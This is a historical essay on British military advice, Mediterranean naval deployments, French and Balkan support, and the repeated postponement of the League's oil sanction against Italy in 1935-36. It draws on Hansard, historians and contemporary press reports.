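### What the Chiefs of Staff told ministers

According to Defence-in-Depth, all the senior military and political figures, including the Chiefs of Staff (the professional heads of the navy, army and air force), thought a resounding victory over Italy the most likely result. Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, who led the navy as First Sea Lord, wrote that Italy would be defeated if it was "mad enough to challenge us", and he doubted that its navy "would ever really prove efficient at sea".

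The Chiefs worried about the damage Britain would suffer even if it defeated Italy. In August 1935 they reported that sanctions carried a grave risk of war with Italy, and that such a war could cripple Britain's efforts to meet the threats from Germany and Japan. Smith finds that most of the cabinet did not know of this warning until they returned from holiday for a meeting on 22 August. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, also warned that even a successful war might leave the fleet temporarily too weak to meet its worldwide responsibilities.

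Britain took the lead at Geneva despite the warning. Baldwin, Hoare, Eden and three other ministers had met the evening before the cabinet meeting and agreed to take part in economic sanctions if necessary. Smith thinks the decision was easier because they suspected that the French would block sanctions, and because Hoare explained that the League could apply them gradually. Ministers had therefore already accepted some risk of war. The Chiefs' advice gave them a reason to keep that risk small by choosing sanctions that Mussolini would tolerate.

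London also warned the commanders in the Mediterranean and Egypt that if Italy attacked first, British forces might have to bear the brunt for some time, according to *The Growing Tension in the Middle East*, a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War. The warning concerned the start of a war and is compatible with confidence about its outcome.

### The reinforcements of August and September

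On 1 August 1935 the Labour MP Seymour Cocks asked Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, whether he would reinforce the Mediterranean Fleet because of the dispute over Ethiopia. Monsell answered "No, Sir" (Hansard), but he reversed this position within weeks.

The Mediterranean Fleet was already Britain's strongest. At the start of the 1930s it had six battleships, one or two aircraft carriers, two cruiser squadrons, four destroyer flotillas and a submarine flotilla, according to *The Mediterranean Fleet from 1930 to the Ethiopian Crisis* (2024). Neither France nor Italy could match it. In late August 1935 nearly all of the fleet was at Malta, and more troops were about to leave England to strengthen the island's defences, according to a caption in the New Zealand Herald.

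Admiral Sir William Fisher, who commanded the fleet, wanted the whole Home Fleet as well. The cabinet and the Admiralty sent him a powerful part of it but kept most of it ready at Portland, on the English south coast, because they feared that too large a reinforcement might start the war it was meant to prevent. In late September more heavy ships went to Gibraltar. Defence-in-Depth gives the resulting balance in capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships.

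| Capital ships in the Mediterranean, late September 1935 | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 5 | 2 |
| Battlecruisers | 2 | 0 |

Italy had only two battleships available because it was rebuilding its other two, though it also had many cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The British margin was still generous by the navy's own later standards. Admiral Dudley Pound, Fisher's successor, recommended starting a war with three battleships, a carrier and eight cruisers against an estimated two Italian battleships and twelve cruisers. Fisher had more than twice as many capital ships within reach in September 1935.

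Italy was trying to use submarines to close the gap in naval strength. Quartararo (1977), in *Imperial Defence in the Mediterranean on the Eve of the Ethiopian Crisis*, found in the naval archives that Italy ordered ten at a cost of 70 million lire and charged them to its budget for the defence of East Africa. But they could not have been ready for a war in the winter of 1935.

### Malta and the Italian air force

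Despite the fleet's superiority at sea, the British withdrew it from Malta, its main base, to Alexandria in Egypt. Malta lies only about sixty miles from Sicily, and they feared that Italian bombers would catch the ships in harbour. By the end of September the fleet was at Alexandria, Port Said and Haifa.

The British had little reliable intelligence about the Italian air force. They accepted inflated reports of its equipment, along with boasts by senior Fascists about its airmen's fighting spirit. The British ambassador in Rome gave some credence to a rumour of a "suicide squadron" of up to 200 volunteers who would crash their aircraft into British ships. Defence-in-Depth concludes that the British moved their fleet because of the Italian air force's reputation, which far exceeded its strength.

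The mistake is easier to understand because nobody had yet seen modern bombers attack a battle fleet. Planners could count Italian aeroplanes but could not tell how many bombs would hit. If they had wrongly left the fleet at Malta, they might have lost several battleships in a morning, whereas moving it to Alexandria unnecessarily mainly caused inconvenience and a loss of prestige.

Malta was exposed because successive governments had not prepared to fight Italy. At the end of 1933 the British government classed Italy as friendly and decided to spend nothing specifically on defence against it. Austin (2004), in *Malta and British Strategic Policy, 1925-43*, calls the neglect of the island between 1930 and 1935 a failure. Halpern, in *The Mediterranean Fleet, 1930-1939*, points to the lack of money during the Depression. Fisher told the diplomat David Kelly that he had once written a paper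 on the island's poor defences, and that his superiors had scolded him for wasting time. Italy was then only fifth or sixth on their list of possible enemies.

In June 1936 Hoare, back in the cabinet as minister for the navy, assured the Commons that Britain had "no intention whatever" of abandoning Malta. The Labour MP Emanuel Shinwell asked whether the government had considered the island's position before it imposed sanctions (Hansard). The Chiefs of Staff had described the danger by August 1935, but by then it was too late to fortify the island before Italy invaded Ethiopia.

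### Defending Alexandria

Alexandria was further from Italy, but it was also far from Gibraltar and Malta, where the navy had always docked and repaired its ships. A ship damaged off Egypt would have had a long and dangerous journey to a dockyard. The fleet also had "virtually no reserves" of anti-aircraft ammunition, according to *The Growing Tension in the Middle East*. After a few heavy raids, ships would have had almost nothing to refill their magazines with. Alexandria's other air defences were very weak.

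That left attack as the best defence. The Royal Air Force would have to bomb the Italian airfields in Cyrenaica, the eastern part of Libya. This plan ran into a series of practical difficulties:

1. Italy had just introduced the Savoia 81, a bomber with a top speed of about 210 miles an hour. The British believed that it was faster than their fighters and could operate some 200 miles further than any light bomber they had in the Middle East.
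2. British bombers could therefore reach the Italian airfields only from landing-grounds close to Egypt's western frontier, and even then at the limit of their range.
3. The desert was hard and flat, so landing-grounds were easy to make. But each one needed fuel and other stores, and the army had to protect it.
4. The railway from Alexandria stopped at Fuka, forty miles short of the small port of Matruh. Matruh could handle little cargo and was unreliable in winter, and the army had too few lorries to carry everything from Fuka.

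Tobruk, across the Libyan border, had a much better harbour, but Britain did not have the forces to take it. The commanders decided to build their forward base around Matruh and extend the railway there.

Aircraft reinforcements were also slow. In a 1938 speech to sailors, quoted by Quartararo, Chatfield said that aeroplanes shipped to Alexandria during the crisis could not be assembled until six weeks after they arrived. Many of the soldiers sent as reinforcements had to keep order in Egypt's towns, because about 80,000 Italians lived in the country and recent riots had been partly anti-British.

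In August and September 1935, the fear about the bases was well founded but fairly narrow. The official history treats an invasion of Egypt from Libya as unlikely at that stage and names only two immediate anxieties, air attack on the fleet in harbour and the vulnerability of the sea routes to Egypt. Italy had similar problems on a larger scale, because a war would at once have cut its sea route to the army in Eritrea.

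### The danger of three enemies

The Chiefs' more lasting worry was that Britain might one day have to fight Germany, Italy and Japan together. In February 1933 they had already warned that Britain's territories in the Far East, the coasts of India and the Dominions, and Britain's "vast trade and shipping" were open to attack. During the Ethiopian war they told the government that it was materially impossible to prepare against a hostile Italy as well as the growing German threat. The cabinet agreed with them that Britain needed allies, above all France, and should restore friendly relations with Italy.

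The Mediterranean Fleet was also supposed to sail through the Suez Canal to Singapore if Japan attacked. Any battleship sunk off Egypt would therefore be unavailable to fight Japan, and the Japanese government would know of the loss.

Britain had a thin margin in capital ships. It had fifteen to Japan's nine, but four of them, *Warspite*, *Malaya*, *Royal Oak* and *Repulse*, were in dockyards for long refits in the autumn of 1935. On a rough count, if Britain had sent nine ships to Singapore to match the Japanese, it would have had two left for the Mediterranean and all other waters.

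| British capital ships | Autumn 1935 | With all four refits finished |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 11 | 15 |
| Left for Europe after sending nine to Singapore | 2 | 6 |
| Left for Europe if Italy had already sunk or disabled two | 0 | 4 |

Germany had two small, heavily armed battleships in service, a third nearly finished and two larger ones under construction. Losing two ships to Italy could so have forced Britain to choose between defending Singapore and defending its own coast. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had this in mind when he wrote that "we now have no naval margin at all", and that losing even one or two ships would be very serious.

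This is a worst case, since it assumes that Japan would have attacked with its whole battle fleet at once. Several Japanese battleships were in dockyards being rebuilt in 1935, so such an attack was some time away. Britain might have returned its damaged ships to service by then, leaving it short only of those that had been sunk.

The three-enemy warning has another weakness as a reason for withholding oil. It was an argument against quarrelling with Italy at all, and by November 1935 Britain had already led fifty governments into sanctions and gathered a fleet at Alexandria. Leaving oil off the list could help prevent a war but was unlikely to restore Mussolini's friendship. In July 1937 the cabinet decided that it could no longer regard Italy as a reliable friend and finally allowed spending on defences against it.

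The Chiefs could rightly reply that an unfriendly Italy at peace was still much better than an Italy that had sunk two battleships. This was the strongest part of their case, but it depended on how likely Mussolini was to attack, and admirals were no better placed than diplomats to judge that. By January, Eden and Drummond thought an attack much less likely than before.

### Chatfield in London and Fisher at sea

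Fisher was even more confident than Chatfield. He expected to "blow the Italians out of the water with the ordinary Mediterranean Fleet", but he also asked for the entire Home Fleet, presumably to keep his losses down.

Fisher and Chatfield agreed on how a war with Italy would end but differed on how much its other consequences mattered. Fisher was responsible for the Mediterranean, while Chatfield had to provide ships for every sea. If Fisher had destroyed the Italian fleet but lost two battleships, he would have won a famous victory, and Chatfield would have had to explain to the cabinet what ships remained to defend Singapore. Chatfield's caution therefore does not show that he had less confidence in the fleet than Fisher did.

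Fisher also wanted the Home Fleet sent to Malta, which London thought too exposed even for the ships already there. Quartararo considers his offensive plan very similar to the one Admiral Andrew Cunningham used when Italy entered the Second World War in 1940, and does not think the resemblance a coincidence. Cunningham could work with such a plan against a stronger Italian navy, which suggests that Fisher's was not bravado.

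Some of the confidence in the fleet was poorly founded, though. The commander of the Home Fleet expected a "strong beginning" to break the morale of what he called a "Latin race". This was prejudice, and ministers could learn nothing from it about Italian gunnery or submarines.

The war of 1940–43 supports parts of both views. British opinions of the Italian air force fell sharply after the first months of fighting, so London had overrated the bombers. But in December 1941 six Italian frogmen disabled the battleships *Queen Elizabeth* and *Valiant* in Alexandria harbour, nine days after Japanese aircraft had sunk *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya. Britain lost the use of two capital ships to a weaker navy just when it needed them against Japan, almost exactly as the Chiefs had feared. The Italians did not have those weapons ready in 1935, but the Chiefs were right that losses to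 Italy could weaken Britain against Japan.

### Historians on the naval advice

Arthur Marder, an American historian of the Royal Navy, wrote an influential article on the crisis in 1969. He argued that the admirals were confident of beating Italy and wanted to avoid war mainly because it might weaken the navy against Japan and Germany.

Quartararo's 1977 article, which draws on British and Italian records, was evidently aimed partly at Marder. Quartararo complains of "untested and misleading assumptions" by historians who had looked almost solely at the diplomacy. Much of the article's evidence concerns practical unreadiness, such as the undefended base at Malta, the unassembled aircraft and the shortages that supply committees were still discussing in November. Quartararo adds that the Axis powers later underestimated Malta too, which implies that the British gave it up too easily in 1935.

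In *The Political and Strategic Dynamics of the Italo-Ethiopian Crisis, 1932-1936* (2015), Morewood and Mallett describe Britain as the dominant power in the Mediterranean and ask why it responded "so feebly". They look for the answer in political and strategic calculations on both sides. Morewood had earlier contrasted the Chiefs of Staff with the "men on the spot", and he is more sceptical than Marder of the advice from London.

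These historians disagree less than they seem to, partly because they are discussing different kinds of readiness. Quartararo's evidence is strongest on the weakness of the bases in the late summer of 1935, and Marder's on the fear of losses. Neither shows that Italy would have beaten Britain, so Morewood and Mallett are right to treat British restraint as needing explanation. The weakness of the bases explains much of the caution in September but much less of it in December, when Hoare himself expected Britain to retaliate with full success.

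Smith is less critical of the government than most. He argues that ministers took the threat of an Italian attack on Britain alone so seriously that extending sanctions to oil would have been "dangerously speculative". He adds that even if they exaggerated the threat, taking sanctions to their logical conclusion required a willingness to face war.

### Whether Britain would have fought alone

Ministers and officers often assumed that Italy would attack Britain and that the other League members would not help. Smith finds that the cabinet learned that fifty nations' votes at Geneva would not bring military support for the fleet. In October the British government sent Paris a series of notes about French help if Italy attacked British ships, and in December Baldwin refused to publish the correspondence (Hansard).

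The assumption of allied help mattered less to the result of a war than to Britain's likely losses. Chatfield and Fisher expected to win with British ships. Allies would have helped mainly by offering nearby harbours, repairing damaged ships and forcing Italy to divide its aircraft. In January the *Daily Telegraph* dismissed the French commitment as "only the slenderest working arrangement", giving Britain just the use of French naval bases, docks and workshops, according to a cable in the United Press Association's *Oil Sanctions*. The fleet at Alexandria lacked docks and workshops, so even this modest help would have been valuable. A more hopeful report that month, also headed *Oil Sanctions*, said that French warships "would not stand idly by" while France mobilised.

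Britain could realistically have had to fight alone for the first few weeks, since Italy could choose the moment and, as Eden told Dulanty that winter, the French had made no preparations on the Italian frontier (Documents on Irish Foreign Policy). It was much less likely to have to fight the whole war alone, and the Chiefs of Staff warned the commanders only of bearing the brunt "for some time".

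### Early 1936

By February 1936 Britain had fixed some of the weaknesses of the previous August. Engineers had extended the railway to Matruh as a single line, so the army and air force could supply a forward base without relying on lorries from Fuka or on the port in winter. The six weeks needed to assemble the first aircraft had long passed. It is less clear how far the factories had made up the shortage of anti-aircraft ammunition, which probably took longer to fix than problems that needed only transport and labour.

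The government had also begun to think it could spare part of the fleet. On 6 November 1935, the day the Committee of Eighteen adopted Proposal IVA, Baldwin hurriedly met Hoare, Monsell and the air minister. According to the United Press Association's *Hurried Meeting*, the *Daily Mail* understood that they had discussed withdrawing two battleships and other vessels from the Mediterranean in return for a step by Mussolini, apparently over Libya. The report may have been wrong about the details, but the decision that Eden disclosed in February is much better attested. Ministers made that decision at about the same time as they decided to support the oil sanction.

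On 11 March 1936, four days after German troops entered the Rhineland, the service ministers told the Cabinet that Britain's position at home and in home waters was disadvantageous for the navy, army, air force and anti-aircraft defences. The British Cabinet's minutes, *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1936), do not give a reason, but the ships concentrated at Alexandria and Gibraltar could not also guard the North Sea. Baldwin reminded his colleagues of his election statement that he would not take part in sanctions again before Britain was adequately armed.

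Alfred Duff Cooper, the war minister, did not expect waiting for rearmament to improve Britain's relative position. He said at the same meeting that in three years Britain would have partly re-equipped its small forces, but Germany would have a hundred divisions and a powerful fleet.

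## What support France and the Mediterranean states would give

Britain could not quickly produce battleships or anti-aircraft ammunition, but France could have lent it some of what the fleet lacked, including the use of docks. The nearest were at Toulon, on the south coast of France, and at Bizerta in Tunisia, close to Sicily. British bombers could also have attacked Turin and Genoa from airfields in the south of France. Smith notes that Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, the air minister, thought these airfields essential to any British air offensive against Italy.

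France could also have tied down Italian forces in the Alps and on Libya's border with Tunisia, which would have made an attack on the fleet less tempting and less damaging. Under the earlier rough assumptions, the largest acceptable increase in the risk of attack was five percentage points. Halving the damage would have raised that limit to ten.

### The French argument for doing little

French ministers had their own reasons to keep this help small:

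1. Italy's friendship let France move troops from the Alps to the German frontier.
2. An oil embargo might lead to war with Italy, or at least end the friendship.
3. France would then have to guard both frontiers.
4. Ethiopia's independence was not worth that danger.

The friendship rested on agreements that Laval and Mussolini signed in Rome on 7 January 1935. France promised Italy some desert south of Libya and a strip of French Somaliland, and gave up its economic claims in most of Ethiopia. In return, Laval hoped for Italian help against Germany. Mussolini took the concessions as permission to conquer Ethiopia, though Laval denied having given any. A correspondent of the New Statesman (1935) called the pact "little more than another pious aspiration", and thought Mussolini had done well out of it.

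The military results were more solid. In June the heads of the two general staffs, Maurice Gamelin and Pietro Badoglio, agreed on joint plans in case Germany attacked. In early July the Paris correspondent of *The Times* reported that a recent agreement allowed the staffs to reduce the garrisons on their common frontier, according to a cable in *No French Support?*. By the autumn France had moved troops from that frontier to face Germany, according to The Spectator's *What France is Saying* (1935), whose correspondent learned this from politicians and journalists in Paris.

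The claim that Italian friendship freed French troops was therefore sound. France's fear of losing that friendship was also more realistic than Britain's fear of a "mad dog" act, which probably would not happen. Mussolini could end the friendship without fighting and at little immediate risk. By March 1936 he had reportedly indicated that he would answer an oil embargo by leaving the League and repudiating the Franco-Italian military agreement.

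Right-wing politicians in Paris went further, telling The Spectator's correspondent that a desperate Mussolini would offer Hitler a free hand in Austria in return for help. Even if Hitler stayed neutral, they said, he would demand something from France and Britain in exchange, perhaps the Baltic port of Memel or part of Czechoslovakia. The correspondent called this fear "really fantastic", because German rearmament had barely begun. Hitler took Austria, the Czech lands and Memel within four years, so the politicians had a fair idea of what he wanted. But the League had never imposed an oil embargo, which suggests that sparing Italy was a poor way to stop him.

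The German danger could also be an argument for the embargo. In January 1936 Wilson found that most delegates in Geneva saw oil as a test of strength with Mussolini and wanted a precedent that the League could use against Germany. France needed such a precedent more than Britain did, but Laval chose Italian help, which Mussolini could withdraw at any time, over a League that might have restrained Germany if it had first restrained Italy. His choice was defensible, since the League had never stopped a great power, but it made the League's failure more likely.

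### What each government asked of the other

France asked for a promise of support before Britain did. When Hoare met Laval in Geneva in September 1935, the French formally requested a firm British commitment in case another country, obviously Germany, later broke the Covenant. The cabinet had not authorized Hoare to give one, and he argued that a united League front would be the best deterrent. The table lists the later exchanges, mainly from Smith's account.

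| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| September: France asks for a firm commitment against future breaches of the Covenant | 26 September: Britain restates Hoare's Assembly speech and says it would have to consider each case in context |
| Late September: Britain asks for support if Italy attacks before sanctions begin | 5 October: France agrees in general terms |
| 14 October: Britain asks for a specific assurance of military support | France agrees, but only if the attack clearly results from League measures decided in common |
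| After 16 October: Britain presses Laval to drop this reservation | 18 October: Laval gives a satisfactory assurance |
| 23 October: the cabinet decides to seek the use of Toulon and Bizerta before it withdraws any cruisers | No agreement by 26 November |
| 7 December: Hoare asks for talks between the army and air staffs | Laval agrees |

According to The Spectator's *British Question and French Answer* (1935), France's answer of 5 October turned a question about the British fleet into one about general principle. The French presumably wanted a rule that would also protect them against Germany. The Spectator was wary of such a rule, arguing that a country might prepare for League action too early or without need, and should not be able to claim armed support from the other members every time.

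Laval used much the same argument against Britain a few days later. Extra British ships had reached the Mediterranean in September, before the League had decided anything, and he suggested that Mussolini could fairly call them a provocation. His argument had some merit, because Britain had acted on its own authority and was now asking France to share the consequences. But by mid-October the League had condemned Italy and was drawing up sanctions with French participation, and Laval knew that the ships were there to deter an Italian attack. His wording also gave France something close to a veto, since Britain could not count on French help over any measure that France had not approved.

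The reservation alarmed the British cabinet when it met on 16 October. Hoare told Eden to go slowly in Geneva while Britain was "still running the risk of being stabbed in the back". The ministers agreed to consider withdrawing two cruisers, which partly met Laval's wishes. He had been telling the British ambassador that a return to normal naval strength would improve the chances of peace, as The Spectator (1935) reported on 18 October. The ministers also decided to warn Laval that a refusal of support would probably become public and gravely damage Anglo-French relations. Laval's own colleagues were uneasy about the delay, and he gave way two days later.

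Laval's assurance left the practical questions unsettled. Notes continued until at least 26 October, the last date in a list read out by an MP and recorded in Hansard. Italy offered to withdraw a division from Libya in exchange for the withdrawal of the two cruisers, and the cabinet was willing if the fleet could first use Toulon and Bizerta. Mussolini dismissed the exchange in early November. At the end of that month, more than five weeks after Laval's promise, the French had still not agreed to open either port.

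### Help if attacked and help at once

The British needed to know whether France would fight and how soon. Laval had answered the first question on 18 October. On 26 November a committee that included most of the senior ministers heard that France had made no preparations for war. Nobody was manning the anti-aircraft guns at Toulon, and the French military authorities said they could not begin to mobilise until Italy attacked. The committee concluded that Britain would have to fight alone at first.

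The *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent wrote in *Oil Sanctions* that French mobilisation meant calling up reservists and needed parliamentary approval. *The Times* replied the next day, in a cable also headed *Oil Sanctions*, that France had to mobilise to man its coastal and anti-aircraft defences, but that its warships could act without waiting. Both could be right, since French cruisers might have put to sea on the first day of a war while Toulon still had no gunners. In that case, a damaged British battleship arriving there would have been little safer from bombers than at Malta.

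France's lack of preparation was a serious weakness because the British expected their worst losses in the first weeks. France could have prepared quietly by manning the guns at Toulon and Bizerta and moving some supplies to the southern airfields. Full mobilisation before an attack was a much bigger step, since it would have taken men from their jobs across the country and might have persuaded Mussolini that France was about to attack him. Laval had good grounds for refusing to mobilise, but they did not justify leaving the guns unmanned.

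### The staff talks

British and French naval officers had been talking since the end of October. On 7 December, at the meeting in Paris that produced the Hoare–Laval peace plan, Hoare asked whether anything would prevent France from helping if Italy attacked the British fleet. Laval replied that the French usually kept their promises, but would first have to be convinced that everything possible had been done to find a settlement. Hoare then asked for army and air talks as well, and was surprised when Laval agreed without conditions.

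Laval may have given way on the talks to make the peace plan easier for Hoare to accept. In *Virtual Ultimatum to Sir Samuel Hoare*, the *Manchester Guardian*'s political correspondent wrote that Laval kept his promise of support but stressed the technical difficulties of helping quickly, and used them to argue for terms that Mussolini would like. Laval could thus benefit from French unreadiness, since Hoare had more reason to settle the longer French help would take.

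By January newspapers were giving very different accounts of what the officers had agreed. The table compares the *Telegraph* and *Times* reports with an earlier one from the Paris edition of the *New York Herald Tribune*, which New Zealand's Northern Advocate carried in *Britain and France Are Prepared* (1936).

| | *Herald Tribune*, 7 January | *Daily Telegraph*, 14 January | *The Times*, 15 January |
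|---|---|---|---|
| French navy | Immediate mobilisation | Not automatically involved | Ships ready to act; Admiralty knows their dispositions |
| French army | Immediate mobilisation | Action only inside France | Talks less advanced; British know the mobilisation plans |
| In the air | Britain may use French airfields | Warning of hostile aircraft crossing France towards England | Not mentioned |
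| British help for France | Ships for the coast, aircraft for industrial centres, motorised troops behind the Alpine front if necessary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The *Herald Tribune* almost certainly exaggerated. Two days after it announced that the final details were complete, Eden told his colleagues that Britain should support an oil sanction only if it had firm assurances of military collaboration. He is unlikely to have set that condition if Britain already had them. The *Telegraph* was probably too pessimistic, at least about the navy. It also warned of labour trouble if British ships used French dockyards. That warning is odd because the Socialist dockers' union had told its members in October not to handle cargoes for Italy.

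*The Times* seems closest to the truth. The naval plans were fairly advanced and the army plans were not, which suited Britain because it was most worried about its ships. The air plans mattered nearly as much, and the *Telegraph*'s version of them would not have helped the fleet at Alexandria. But *The Spectator* (1936) concluded on 3 January that fears of an Italian attack on the fleet no longer had any substance. Mussolini also could not know how quickly France would move, and he now faced a French government that had publicly admitted to making plans against him.

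### French opinion

Laval could not easily have mobilised a divided country. Demonstrations took place almost every day in the first weeks of October. On the 12th a group of right-wing deputies asked him in an open letter why France should punish Italy when nobody had imposed sanctions on Germany for bringing back conscription in March. Supporters and opponents of sanctions marched in Paris and Nice the same day, and the police struggled to keep order. French fascist organisations paid for the posters against sanctions that covered hoardings in Paris, and much of the city's press took Italy's side.

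The General Staff contended that French soldiers would march only to defend French soil. Officers and their allies told The Spectator's correspondent, "The Frenchman will not put on his uniform again except to resist actual invasion". This judgement was as much political as military, and it came from people who disliked the policy, but Laval evidently took the mood seriously. In an interview of 13 October, reported in *Stand with Britain*, he reassured anyone afraid of military sanctions that he had never discussed them with British ministers. The Spectator later pointed out that helping Britain to resist an attack was not a military sanction, but a frightened public might not have noticed the difference.

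The League also had strong support in France. The former prime ministers Édouard Herriot, who sat in Laval's cabinet, and Joseph Paul-Boncour had pressed in Geneva for a clear French statement in favour of the Covenant. Even right-wing politicians admitted that Herriot might win the support of most of the nation. By late December many observers thought Laval had lost the confidence of the Chamber. He survived partly because deputies wanted to pass the budget before the year ended, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Behind Britain* (1935).

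Laval therefore exaggerated when he treated French opinion as a fixed limit on what he could do. A prime minister who wanted to help Britain could have sought votes on the left and among Herriot's followers, though he would have risked his majority on the right and might well have fallen. But the fear of losing Italy went beyond Laval and his friends. Laval fell in January, and Smith finds that his successors, Albert Sarraut and Flandin, were no more willing to alienate Mussolini.

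### Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia

In December Britain also asked Yugoslavia, Greece and Turkey whether they would support it if Italy attacked. All three said yes, restating a duty that they already had under Article 16 and that the sanctioning states had jointly reaffirmed in October. The replies, as newspapers reported them, offered no specific harbours, ships or troops.

The three countries were well placed, however. Yugoslavia bordered Italy in the north-east and faced it across the Adriatic, Turkey lay opposite the Italian-held Dodecanese islands, and Greek harbours, much nearer to Italy than Alexandria, could have sheltered British ships. None had a navy that could fight Italy's, but Mussolini would have had to guard against them while most of his best-equipped troops were in Africa or on their way there. Even answering was a risk for them, because they were individually weak and close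 to Italy.

Eden was probably right to think that the assurances had shocked the Italians. According to Wilson, Baron Pompeo Aloisi, Italy's representative in Geneva, complained of a military alliance against his country in the Mediterranean. Wilson reported on 27 January that the assurances, together with Britain's own military efforts, had "taken the edge off" British fears of an attack. They were probably worth more as a deterrent than they would have been in a battle, because even a vague promise of help can deter an attacker, who has to allow for the possibility that it is genuine.

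German observers in Geneva were also alarmed, and told Wilson that the measures against Italy were a rehearsal for similar ones against Germany. Paul Scheffer, a Berlin journalist who believed in international cooperation, thought such a threat would make his government less willing to negotiate. Most of the other delegates disagreed. The French could take some comfort from the German reaction, because it suggested that helping Britain in the Mediterranean might also help France on the Rhine.

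### Who was leaving whom alone

Hoare's complaint that Britain stood alone was largely true of preparations in November 1935, although other countries had promised support. British ships and men were in danger every day, while France had not even manned the guns of a port that those ships might need. By late January, Britain was much less alone in its preparations. It had assurances from four Mediterranean countries and a naval plan with France, the most important of them, and the new Foreign Secretary, Eden, no longer expected an attack. If isolation had been the main reason for withholding oil sanctions, that reason was growing weaker.

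The French complained that Britain wanted help against Italy without promising any against Germany. This was not literally true, because Britain and Italy had both guaranteed France's frontier with Germany under the Locarno treaty of 1925. Britain had therefore given France a firmer promise about the Rhine than it had ever received about the Mediterranean. In October the press also carried a British warning, printed in *Britain "Astonished"*, that a success for the Covenant would be a precedent for Britain's conduct in other crises, but that Britain would feel released from its obligations if others broke theirs.

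Locarno did not cover Austria or Czechoslovakia, and it did not speed up British help. Right-wing politicians in Paris wanted the British and French general staffs to resume their pre-1914 talks. The Spectator's correspondent told them that British opinion would never agree while France was so uncertain about its League duties. Britain was withholding the plans that would have made its promise useful until France committed itself to those duties, and France was doing much the same to Britain.

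The French had the stronger claim, because sending divisions back to the Alps to help Britain would have weakened the German frontier, and the British army was too small to fill the gap. The Spectator, which had little sympathy for Laval, called it "not unreasonable" that he should ask what Britain would do in that case. Britain was asking France to accept a lasting danger on the Rhine in order to reduce a temporary one in the Mediterranean. It could at least have offered to plan for both, though a promise would not have solved the problem completely.

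In early March 1936, France again asked Britain for immediate support against German aggression, even if Italy abandoned Locarno. The French feared that Germany would then call the whole treaty void and send troops into the Rhineland, and they doubted that Britain would act fast enough in the first days of a war. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Support Asked* (1936), the cabinet considered the request on 5 March but, the *News-Chronicle* understood, made no final decision. German troops entered the Rhineland two days later.

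## How the oil decision was put off from November 1935 to March 1936

The Committee of Eighteen accepted an oil ban in principle four months before German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, but by that day it had still not set a starting date. It had put the decision off five times. Governments gave different reasons each time, and these can be tested against the order of events. For example, if fear of an Italian attack held Britain back, Britain should have acted when that fear faded.

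| Date | Who wanted the delay | Ground given | When Italy's stocks would have run out if a ban had begun that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Laval, with British consent | He was too busy in Paris to attend | Early to mid-March |
| 13 December | The committee's chairman, with British agreement | The Hoare–Laval plan was under discussion | Mid- to late March |
| 19 December | Laval above all | The plan might still be a basis for talks | Late March or early April |
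| 22 January | Britain, among others | The League needed a technical study | Late April or early May |
| 2 March | Flandin | Another appeal for peace talks | June |

The last column is based on the experts' February estimate that Italy had enough oil for three to three and a half months, and assumes that American companies sold no more than they had before 1935. The last big battle ended on 31 March, so a ban would have had to begin by mid-December to cause a general shortage before the battle ended. Even during such a shortage, the army could have kept fighting with fuel taken from civilians.

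### Riddell's proposal

On 2 November 1935, the day Coulondre explained why oil was not on the list, Walter Riddell of Canada proposed extending the sanctions to oil, coal, iron and steel, though he had no instructions to do so. Four days later the committee adopted the idea as Proposal IVA. According to *Oil Sanctions*, a British official bulletin, the proposal was conditional on an investigation showing that the new bans could work, which depended partly on countries outside the League. The condition was sensible, but it also gave any government that wanted a delay a respectable reason to ask for one.

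Canada had just elected a Liberal government, which did not want credit for the oil proposal. On 1 December Ernest Lapointe, the acting prime minister, announced that Riddell had expressed only "his own personal opinion", according to the press cable *Canadian Attitude*. The *New York Times* reported from Ottawa that ministers thought the British had used Riddell to do their work. The Evening Star's *Peace Possibilities* (1935) explained that French-speaking Quebec had always opposed taking part in European quarrels, and that Lapointe had campaigned on the danger of another war. It added that Canada exported no oil, yet would seem to have started a war if Italy bombed the British fleet over the embargo.

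William Lyon Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, said on 6 December that the statement concerned only the proposal's origin, not its merits, according to *Oil Sanctions*, another cable with the same title. In February he told parliament that a cable ordering Riddell to take no stand had reached Riddell too late, and that the full story would show that the disavowal had averted a war, according to *The Oil Sanctions*.

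Canada's disavowal is unlikely to have delayed the oil decision. The committee had adopted Proposal IVA almost a month earlier and had already postponed its November meeting. *Pressure on Duce* (Poverty Bay Herald, 1935) reported that the committee's Portuguese chairman, Augusto de Vasconcellos, expected the Canadian statement to make no difference to its work.

The disavowal pleased Rome. An Italian spokesman suggested that the oil ban might never come up unless another country took on the unpleasant task of proposing it. In early February, Eden told the Argentine ambassador in Rome that Britain very much wanted an embargo but did not wish to take the lead, according to a telegram published by the US State Department.

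### Laval asks for time

The committee was due to meet on 29 November to consider putting the ban into force. On Saturday 23 November Laval, who was both French prime minister and foreign minister, asked the British ambassador in Paris, Sir George Clerk, for a postponement. His government was in difficulty at home, and he said he could not get away. The British agreed that he ought to attend. If the bulletin has the date right, Laval made his request two days before he saw the Italian ambassador, Cerruti, on the 25th, so Cerruti's hints that day cannot have caused it. Laval may still have wanted the delay for Italy's sake, since reports from Paris said he would use it for further efforts at conciliation.

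The press expected the British Cabinet to use the extra time to consider whether the existing sanctions were working well enough for the harsher ones to wait. The existing measures had been in force for one week, far too short a time to tell.

The Italian advance had stalled, so Ethiopia lost little ground during this first delay. Hastings Lees-Smith, a Labour MP, argued in the Commons on 24 February that the delay had done its real harm in the United States. He said that in November Harold Ickes, the American interior secretary, had told the oil companies that selling to Italy went against government policy, and that they had been ready to comply. Once word spread that Laval wanted a delay, the Washington correspondents of the British newspapers reported that European hesitation was embarrassing the administration. After the Hoare–Laval plan, the *Times* correspondent wrote that "little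 is left here of the earlier mood of hopefulness" (Hansard).

Lees-Smith was probably right about the mood but too generous to the companies, because American shipments to Italy had already passed half a million barrels in October, before anyone in Geneva had wavered. Eden answered him with the experts' figures. The American share of Italy's oil purchases had risen from 6.3 per cent in the first nine months of 1935 to 17.8 per cent in the last three. The share from Persia, the only source in which a British company had an interest, had fallen from 13 to 4.4 per cent.

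### December

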